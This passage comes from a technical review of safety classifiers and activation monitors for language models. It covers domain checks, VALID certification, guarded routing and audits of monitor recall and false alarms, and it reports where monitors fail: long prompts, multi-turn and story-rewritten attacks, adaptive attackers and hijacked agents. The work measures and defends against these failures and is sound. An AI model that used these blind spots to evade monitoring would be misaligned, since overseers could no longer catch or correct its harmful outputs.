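Chemists call a pair of similar molecules with very different effects an activity cliff. The previous section gave the example of acrolein, an aldehyde whose toxicity does not fit the pattern of its family. A guarantee based on distance must assume there are no such cliffs, for instance that the true label never changes within some distance of a labelled example.

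Many small changes in wording can turn a harmless text into a harmful one. "How do I open my front door without a key?" becomes a request for help with burglary if "my" changes to "my neighbour's". Adding "not" to a safety instruction can turn good advice into dangerous advice. An embedding that mainly captures the topic will place both versions close together, so if one is in the training set, the domain check will classify the other as familiar.

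Ronchetti's second task gives some evidence of this. An answer that contradicts its source passage shares most of its vocabulary with one that agrees, and the text encoder could barely separate the two even when given the whole text. The activations could separate them on short inputs, so a developer may be able to avoid some cliffs by changing the embedding.

Other cases have no such solution because the text of the request doesn't show whether it is harmful. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks for their probes partly because harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their own systems. An attacker and a defender may use exactly the same words to ask for a scan of a network for weaknesses. No embedding of that request alone can separate the two, though the rest of the conversation sometimes can.

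### Harmless traffic is varied and keeps changing

Enforcing a strict domain means rejecting much of what people legitimately ask. Šléher and colleagues' word-count network with a threshold of 0.99 rejected 99.2% of the general web questions. This is right for a service that covers only law, finance and health, but a general assistant routinely receives such questions. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model that they prompted to act as a router, rejected 99.8% of the unfamiliar texts but routed only 26.4% of the familiar questions correctly.

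Traffic also changes after the developer has set the boundary, as new products, news events and school terms bring new topics. Suppose a check flags 5% of familiar harmless conversations and half of those on new topics. If a fifth of the traffic moves to new topics, the share flagged rises from 5% to

$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 14\%.$$

Out of a million harmless conversations, the operator would have to review 140,000 instead of 50,000, although nothing dangerous has happened.

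The developer can add the new topics to the training negatives and widen the domain. But a domain that includes every kind of ordinary conversation also includes many harmful conversations, since people can discuss harmful subjects in ordinary language.

### People choose their inputs

Some users look for inputs that the classifier will miss. This breaks the exchangeability that the conformal guarantees depend on, even if the attacker's inputs all lie inside the domain. A stated reliability is an average over some distribution of cases, and an attacker is free to use only the cases where the classifier fails. If a classifier misses 1% of random rewordings of a harmful request, and the results for different rewordings are independent, someone who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

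A distance check doesn't solve this. It accepts inputs that stay close to harmless training examples, so someone who knows about the check has a reason to write such inputs. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence. They cite work arguing that such a reduction is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. The chemicals a regulator assesses don't adapt to the model, so QSAR validation was not designed for this problem.

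### Long conversations differ from short training examples

The drop in AUROC on long prompts in Ronchetti's audit is part of a wider pattern. The table gives the AUROC of the activation score for both models and both tasks, with stored examples of at most 256 tokens.

| Task | Model | Up to 256 tokens | 257–1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Qwen3.5 4B | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 |
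| Harmful content | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 |
| Unsupported answers | Qwen3.5 4B | 0.995 | 0.725 | 0.598 |
| Unsupported answers | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.992 | 0.695 | 0.513 |

One cause is that activations shift as a text gets longer. In the second task, Ronchetti compared the mean activation vector of the stored acceptable examples with that of new acceptable ones. On the Qwen model, their cosine similarity was 0.840 for short inputs, 0.179 for medium ones and 0.255 for long ones. Acceptable long texts were therefore far from the stored examples, and a strict distance check would have rejected them.

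The guard also uses the activations at the last token only, which dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text. Finally, its text encoder truncates every input to 256 tokens. In the second task, this removed the question and the answer from 61–66% of medium inputs and all long inputs. Truncation did little damage in the harmful-content task, where the harmful topic ran through the whole prompt. The test therefore doesn't show how the guard would handle one harmful paragraph hidden in a long harmless document.

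Ronchetti then tried several repairs. He first added a second bank of examples longer than 512 tokens, which the guard used for all inputs over 256 tokens. For long prompts in the harmful-content task, this raised the activation score's average AUROC from 0.554 to 0.722. Scoring the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it further to 0.828 (95% confidence interval 0.790 to 0.861). The best version of the full system reached 0.886. For long inputs in the other task, no repair raised the activation score's AUROC above 0.607.

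These repairs needed 50 long examples of each class. A developer whose 12 positives are all short has no long positives to put in the second bank. Kramár and colleagues wanted to avoid training on long inputs because doing so increased costs more than tenfold. They found that probes that used the highest-scoring token or window helped with long inputs, but that wider generalization also required varied training data. They don't consider the problem of multi-turn conversations fully solved.

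*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a more extreme example from a task unrelated to harm. Its probes detect whether a question lacks the information needed to answer it. In three of four language models, probes trained on single questions had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.55 on the turns of a conversation. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe mostly ranks cases in the wrong order. Probes trained on conversations reached 0.925 to 0.935, so the activations still contained the signal, but its direction was 57 to 81 degrees away from the directions learned from single questions.

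Longer conversations are not always harder to classify. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.91 for conversations of six or more turns and 0.85 for those of three or fewer. Part of the gap may reflect how common violations are in each group, because F1 depends on that. Still, the result is good evidence that length alone does not make every activation-based detector ineffective, so developers should measure its effect.

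### Using a domain check as a warning

A domain check can still be useful if the developer does not treat it as a guarantee. The developer can send any input the check flags as outside the boundary to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer, whatever the first classifier's score. A false warning leads to one extra review. If the check misses an input outside the boundary, that input is treated as it would have been without the check.

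Selective review can be cheap. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a prompted model, at about a fiftieth of the cost of the prompted model alone. However, only cases with middling probe scores went to the prompted model, so a new kind of attack may get a confidently harmless score and never reach it. A distance check could catch some of these cases because it doesn't depend on the probe's confidence.

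Bonnasse-Gahot found that accuracy declined gradually with distance instead of dropping sharply at a boundary, which suggests using distance as a graded signal and putting the most distant inputs first in the queue. Simple measurable properties are also worth checking. For example, Ronchetti switches between two banks using only the number of tokens, which adds no delay.

The warning helps only if the reviewer is better than the first classifier at judging unfamiliar cases. A second probe trained on the same 12 positives probably wouldn't be.

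### Narrowing the deployment

Alternatively, an operator can narrow the service until a domain exists. If a chatbot answers only medical questions, people can describe its subject and collect plenty of text on it. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical limit on off-topic replies that holds for every prompt, including those written by attackers.

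Their method, VALID, works as follows:

1. Train a small language model, the guide $G$, from scratch on text from the permitted domain.
2. For a prompt $x$, let the main model $L$ write a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens.
3. Compare the probability $L(y \mid x)$ that the main model gave this reply with the guide's probability $G(y)$, which the guide computes without seeing the prompt.
4. Release the reply if $\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$, where $k$ is a threshold chosen by the operator.
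5. Otherwise try again, up to $T$ times in total, and then decline to answer.

The probability that the whole system $M$ releases a given reply then satisfies

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

If $L(y \mid x)$ is greater than $2^{kN} G(y)$, the system always rejects the reply, so the probability of releasing it is zero. Otherwise, each attempt produces the reply with probability at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, and there are at most $T$ attempts, so the probability of releasing it is at most $T \cdot 2^{kN} G(y)$. This bound does not depend on the prompt because the guide does not take the prompt as input. If an attacker keeps making the main model more likely to write a forbidden reply, $L(y \mid x)$ eventually exceeds $2^{kN} G(y)$ and the system rejects the reply.

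Emde and colleagues illustrate the ratio with a main model that gives each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 per token to an on-topic reply and 0.01 to an off-topic one. Take replies of 20 tokens with $k = 2$ and $T = 1$. The ratio per token is 2 for the on-topic reply and 10 for the off-topic one. The limit is $2^2 = 4$, so the system releases the first and rejects the second. For any other prompt, the probability of releasing that same off-topic reply is at most

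$$(4 \times 0.01)^{20} = 0.04^{20} \approx 10^{-28}.$$

This figure limits one exact sequence of tokens, but an attacker would be satisfied with any wording of the same content. If each of the 20 tokens had 25 acceptable alternatives with the same guide probability, there would be $25^{20}$ versions of the reply. Their limits would add up to $(25 \times 0.04)^{20} = 1$, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute a useful total over all forbidden replies. They instead report the largest limit for any single reply in a finite collection of off-topic texts and call it $\epsilon$.

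### What domain certification costs

The researchers tested VALID on three domains: Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science, and medical question answering. The guides had 34 to 184 million parameters, while the main models had 2 or 8 billion. The medical guide's training data included about 200,000 question-answer pairs, and the off-topic texts for that domain came from a general question-answering collection with its medical categories removed. When $k$ was set to reject 10% of on-topic texts, the limit was below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of off-topic texts in all three domains.

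Separating on-topic from off-topic texts was easier than certifying. In the medical domain, one threshold rejected 99% of off-topic texts and only 1% of on-topic ones. A certificate has to cover the worst text in the collection, and at $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ the system rejected 15% of on-topic texts.

Emde and colleagues also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, counting an answer as correct only if the system would have released it. The last column applies each limit to a service that receives 10 requests per second, or about 315 million a year.

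| Limit $\epsilon$ | PubMedQA score | Expected releases of one given off-topic reply per year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.4% | no limit |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7% | 3,154 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7% | 0.03 |

The last column holds even if every request is an attack, but only for replies in the collection of off-topic texts. The limit of $10^{-5}$ seems too weak for a serious harm at this volume, and the limit of $10^{-10}$ removes about a third of the correct answers. Allowing more attempts per prompt reduced refusals and weakened the certificate only slightly, though each extra attempt adds computation.

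The method suits a developer with few positives because it needs none. The guide learns from permitted text, and almost any other text can serve as an off-topic example. The method's main weakness is that the guide is not given the question. A guide for a tax chatbot would give "Once a year" the same probability whether the question was how often a tax report is due or how often a person should shower, though the answer is sensible only for the tax report. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

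### Guarded query routing

In guarded query routing, which Šléher and colleagues tested, a router sends each question to a permitted field or rejects it. Routing narrows a deployment with fewer resources than VALID and needs no examples of the questions to reject, but it provides no certificate. The word-count network scores each field separately and rejects a question if every score is below the threshold.

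The researchers compared routers using the harmonic mean of the share of familiar questions routed correctly and the share of unfamiliar texts rejected. This score is low if either share is low. The word-count network scored 87.7% and took about 4 milliseconds per question, while Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt scored 91.7% and took 63 milliseconds.

These rates come from seven collections of unfamiliar text and may not hold on others. Even the word-count network accepted 19.4% of the Slovak hate speech. A router also checks only the question, so someone could ask a medical question and add text that makes the model write about something else. A check on the reply might catch this, so an operator could use a router for incoming questions and VALID for outgoing replies.

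### Outside the domain and harmful are different properties

A medical chatbot can produce every combination of on-topic or off-topic and harmless or harmful text.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | a correct list of flu symptoms | a dangerously wrong dose |
| Off topic | "The sky is blue", repeated | instructions for tax fraud |

Emde and colleagues make this distinction in their definitions. They certify only against forbidden texts, leaving out off-topic text that is harmless and that nobody would want to extract. An operator may also forbid harmless text, such as love poems that could use up a medical chatbot's computing budget.

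Limiting off-topic replies does not prevent a model from giving the wrong dose. The guide may not distinguish a correct medical sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, and the researchers say that their method probably can't align a model with its operator's values. In one of their own examples, a meal planner produced toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. They describe this as a failure to stay in the domain, but a toxic recipe is still a recipe, and its wording might well resemble that of the ordinary recipes used to train a guide.

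A harm classifier doesn't keep a service on topic. In Šléher and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged none of the 128 harmless questions about machine learning, so it wouldn't keep such questions out of a legal service.

For a narrowed deployment, the two kinds of protection add up:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{harmful and off topic}) + P(\text{harmful and on topic}).$$

A domain restriction can reduce the first term without any harmful examples. To bound the second, the developer still needs confirmed positives from inside the domain, and a narrower domain contains fewer of them. If only one of the four incidents in the invented example concerns the chatbot's subject, even a classifier that was developed without that incident and correctly flagged it would have a 95% lower bound on recall of only 5%.

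## Audits of classifiers under operating conditions

Nearly all traffic is harmless, even in a service restricted to one subject, so a classifier can rank harmful outputs above almost all harmless ones and still produce far more false alarms than reviewers can read. An audit under operating conditions therefore measures errors on realistic traffic, at the threshold the operator will use. If an alarm interrupts a whole task or conversation, the audit counts errors per task or conversation.

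### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose a service produces a million outputs, of which ten are harmful. A classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags eight of the harmful outputs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so reviewers have to read about 1,250 outputs for each harmful one they find. In general,

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\text{harmful cases}}{\text{harmless cases}} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

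In the example, the last fraction is 80, which is small compared with the about 100,000 harmless outputs for each harmful one. AUROC does not account for the share of harmful cases.

The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0008% for half of the alarms to be real at the same recall. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes about 374,000 independent negatives, according to the sample-size formula for false-alarm limits.

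The classifier in the example is about as good as a real one. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 responses from seven language models. The sources of the prompts labelled about half of them malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, so the base rate depends on whether one counts prompts or outputs. After training on about 30,000 of these responses, their best guard model had a recall of 87.6%, and 74.9% of its alarms were correct. This implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%. If ten outputs in a million were harmful, about one in 1,240 of the same guard's alarms would be correct.

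*StepShield* (2026) calculates that about 60% of a monitor's alerts would be correct if 8.1% of cases were rogue, as in its test set, given 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-alarm rate. The paper says this holds "even at realistic base rates", but if ten cases in a million were rogue, about one alert in 5,900 would be correct.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* shows the same effect in detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector in this 2026 study had an AUROC of 0.879. It would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of runs were attacks, and about 250 if 0.1% were. The figures also depend on which harmless runs are in the test, because the detectors flagged harmless runs that resembled attacks more often than ordinary ones. A developer who tests only on ordinary traffic may therefore underestimate false alarms for users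 whose harmless work resembles attacks, such as security professionals.

A second classifier can reduce the number of flagged outputs. If it has the same error rates as the classifier in the example and its errors are independent of the first one's, running it on the 10,008 flagged outputs leaves about six hits and 100 false alarms. Real classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

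### False alarms add up over a task

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and a monitor may check each step. If each check has a false-alarm rate $p$ and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a harmless task with $n$ checks is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Checks per task | Harmless tasks with an alarm, at 5% per check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
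| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

The checks are rarely independent. With ten checks, the share of harmless tasks flagged can be anywhere from 5%, if all the false alarms occur in the same tasks, to 50%, if no two ever do. The operator therefore can't work out from the per-check rate alone how many tasks the monitor will interrupt. To keep the rate per task at 5% with ten independent checks, the developer would need a rate of about 0.5% per check. Calibrating on the highest score in each harmless task is simpler, as with the conversations in the invented example.

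### Gao's three levels of claim

Gao's audit of activation monitors, from October 2026, distinguishes three levels of claim, each requiring more evidence than the last:

1. *Representation accessibility*: a probe fixed in advance ranks held-out cases well, so the activations contain usable information about the target.
2. *Restricted predictive value*: adding activations clearly improves on a strong classifier that sees only the text and other information visible at the same moment.
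3. *Alarm-policy validity*: a threshold set on independent cases keeps false alarms within the limit on new data and still catches enough of the unsafe cases, in a test with enough positives to tell.

Before this audit, Gao set 80% as the minimum sufficient recall, but does not present that figure as a universal standard. The developer must also state what the monitor predicts, when it reads the activations and what counts as one case. A program then assigns the highest level that the evidence supports.

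Gao sets thresholds using the rule for false-alarm limits described earlier, at 95% confidence, with the highest score from each harmless calibration case. If there are too few cases to support a limit, the rule sets no threshold and the monitor raises no alarms. The resulting false-alarm rate of zero does not count as a success.

Gao applied this procedure in four settings:

- Models Under Pressure (MUP) asks whether a user's input describes a high-stakes situation.
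- LASR asks whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, before it has written anything.
- AgentDojo asks whether an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B will carry out a malicious instruction that it has just read in a tool's output.
- ST-WebAgentBench asks whether an agent working in customer-management software will fail its task.

The table shows results for monitors that combine activations with visible information. The false-alarm rates in brackets are those on test data.

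| Setting | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | Recall at the 5% limit | Recall at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% (0.0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

In the first two settings, the monitors stayed within the false-alarm limits but missed more than a fifth of the positives. Activations improved recall, which without them was 37.8% on MUP and 61.3% on LASR at the 5% limit. Part of the shortfall on MUP may come from the small calibration set. With 69 cases, the rule had to set the 5% threshold at the highest score of any harmless case, and actual false alarms were far below the limit.

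Leakage could also have inflated the LASR result, because 207 of the 969 test requests had appeared in the training data. With those requests removed, recall at the 5% limit was still 70.7%.

On AgentDojo, a secondary monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had the highest AUROC, 0.922, but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit. The primary activation monitor caught two. AUROC compares individual attempts, whereas the threshold depends on the highest-scoring harmless attempts. With 100 calibration cases, the rule set the threshold at the second-highest score, and no unsafe test case scored above it.

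The high false alarm rates mentioned earlier, 18.7% to 20.0% instead of 10%, also come from AgentDojo. For the activation monitor, four of the 100 calibration cases scored above the threshold, compared with 14 of the 75 test cases. If both sets came from the same distribution, a result this bad would occur less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases. Schirmer and colleagues mostly kept false alarms within their limits, but they used mathematical problems from a single collection, where such a difference is less likely.

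ST-WebAgentBench provided only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. A 10% limit requires at least 29 such cases and a 5% limit requires at least 59, so the rule abstained at both limits.

None of the four settings reached the level of a valid alarm policy. MUP and LASR reached restricted predictive value. The other two reached only representation accessibility, because activations did not clearly improve on the information already visible. On AgentDojo, for example, the monitor caught the same 22 unsafe cases at the 10% limit with or without activations.

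An additional experiment on LASR shows how AUROC can mislead a developer choosing between classifiers. Training the probe for low false-alarm rates reduced AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao treats this as exploratory because the test results were already known. A similar attempt at the 5% limit reduced recall.

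### Limits of the audit

The AgentDojo results depend on an unusual way of counting. Each case consists of ten attempts at the same task, which can include both safe and unsafe attempts. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one safe attempt, and as a detection if it flagged at least one unsafe attempt. This may suit a system that retries tasks, but it doesn't describe an agent that tries once or stops at the first alarm.

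When Gao repeated the analysis with one attempt per case, the combined monitor's recall at the 10% limit ranged from 0% to 95.7%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. Only four of the ten versions had enough harmless cases to set a 5% threshold.

The test also had only 38 unsafe cases, two fewer than its own minimum, so Gao labels the AgentDojo result "support-insufficient". Catching none of the 38 is still strong evidence of low recall under these conditions. If the cases are independent, the 95% upper bound on recall is 7.6%. The result is weaker evidence about activation monitors in general, because both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo involved only one type of attack.

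MUP and LASR were retrospective analyses of benchmarks whose earlier results were known. Gao did not choose the four settings at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often such monitors fail in practice. The audit also did not measure the cost of reviewing alarms or test the monitors against attackers who adapt to them.

For a developer with only four incidents, a minimum of 40 unsafe cases is sobering.

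### How Google and Anthropic tested production classifiers

Developers at Google and Anthropic had far more data, much of it synthetic. Kramár and colleagues list about 3,200 training prompts for their Gemini probes, including 1,969 cyberattack requests. Security experts selected and labelled the short attacks, and the researchers generated the multi-turn conversations synthetically.

The researchers deliberately made the test data different from the training data. Ordinary traffic for training came from one Google service, and ordinary traffic for validation and testing came from another. They set thresholds on prompts unrelated to coding and measured false alarms on coding prompts. They also surrounded requests with code to build test prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

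The table compares two linear probes. One averages over all tokens, and the other, which was selected for further experiments, uses the highest-scoring window of ten tokens.

| Test data | Error | Linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | false alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts | false alarms | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmless security questions | false alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% |
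| Short attacks | misses | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | misses | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks over several turns | misses | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | misses | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | misses | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The linear probe missed about one in seven short attacks but nearly all attacks in long prompts, so a test on short attacks alone would have overstated how many attacks it catches. The selected probe is much better, but its false-alarm rate of 0.7% still means 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts, which is one reason to pass uncertain cases to a stronger model.

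Choosing the threshold also took some trial and error. An early version of the error measure gave ordinary false alarms 50 times the weight of misses. False alarms were low but miss rates were extremely high, so Kramár and colleagues reduced the ratio to ten.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. Their harmful test set combined about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions with 2,500 prompts that had succeeded in earlier red-teaming.

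The researchers measured performance at false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. In ordinary AUROC, false-alarm rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis. They considered recall at a single false-alarm rate too noisy for comparing classifiers.

Red-teamers wrote those 2,500 prompts to attack other classifiers and knew nothing of the new ones. The results therefore don't show how well the new classifiers would resist someone trying to evade them, and the researchers recommend testing this before deployment.

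*Constitutional Classifiers++* covers both such attacks and live traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems and paid red-teamers to find attacks that work on eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Refusals in production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts |
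|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two-stage system with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The first two systems both had lower refusal rates in production than the 0.1% their thresholds allowed on WildChat. This change from test to production was favorable, unlike the one in Gao's AgentDojo test. The production figures include refusals of any kind, so they are weak evidence of how many harmful exchanges got through.

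Red-teaming can reveal misses, but paid testers' attempts are not a random sample of real attacks, so vulnerabilities per attempt are not a miss rate. The small counts also make comparisons uncertain. Of the 14 vulnerabilities in the first and last systems, only one was in the last. If the two were equally robust and all attempts independent, the last system would have had at most one about 15% of the time. The bounty program also did not find every vulnerability. Experts working outside it found attacks that worked across all the questions on the two-stage system without the probe, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

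Some weaknesses appear only when the whole system runs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifier itself worked, and they recommend testing the system from end to end. A developer with a dozen harmful examples can do this with little effort by sending them through the live system and checking that each one reaches a reviewer. This tests the connections between the parts, but provides little evidence about recall on new kinds of attack.

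### What reviewers can learn from live traffic

Developers can quickly collect new negative examples from live traffic. When a new product or news event changes what people write about, the developer can recalibrate the classifier on a few hundred recent conversations, after checking the high-scoring ones for harm. With a trial run alongside the live service, as at Anthropic, the developer can estimate the number of alarms before any user is affected, but not how attackers will respond once the system starts refusing requests.

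Reviewing alarms yields new positives slowly. In the example with ten harmful outputs in a million, reviewers who read all 10,008 alarms would find eight positives, perhaps from only two or three incidents. These positives are useful for training, but they can't be used to estimate recall because the classifier flagged all of them. Adding them to a test set would raise the measured recall even though the classifier would still miss just as much harm.

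The two missed outputs are among the 989,992 that the classifier did not flag. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of these, they have only a 2% chance of finding at least one of the two. If they found none, the 95% upper bound on missed outputs would be about 300, so recall could still be below 3%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to read about 770,000 outputs.

Reviewers can search more efficiently by sampling some outputs more heavily than others. For example, they could read the 10,000 unflagged outputs with the highest scores and a random 1,000 of the other 980,000. To estimate total misses, they would count each miss in the first group once and each miss in the random sample 980 times. This works well if most missed outputs score just below the threshold. If outputs from a new kind of attack score very low, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally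 far too high. Sampling heavily by other signals, such as user complaints or a different type of classifier, may find some of these attacks.

Labelling errors are also a problem at such low rates. In Mishra and colleagues' data, one person marked 161 of 1,050 responses as harmful and another marked 103. Even a far more careful reviewer, who wrongly marks one harmless output in 1,000 as harmful, would report about ten misses in a random sample of 10,000 unflagged outputs, when the expected number of real misses is 0.02. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss before the developer counts it or trains on it.
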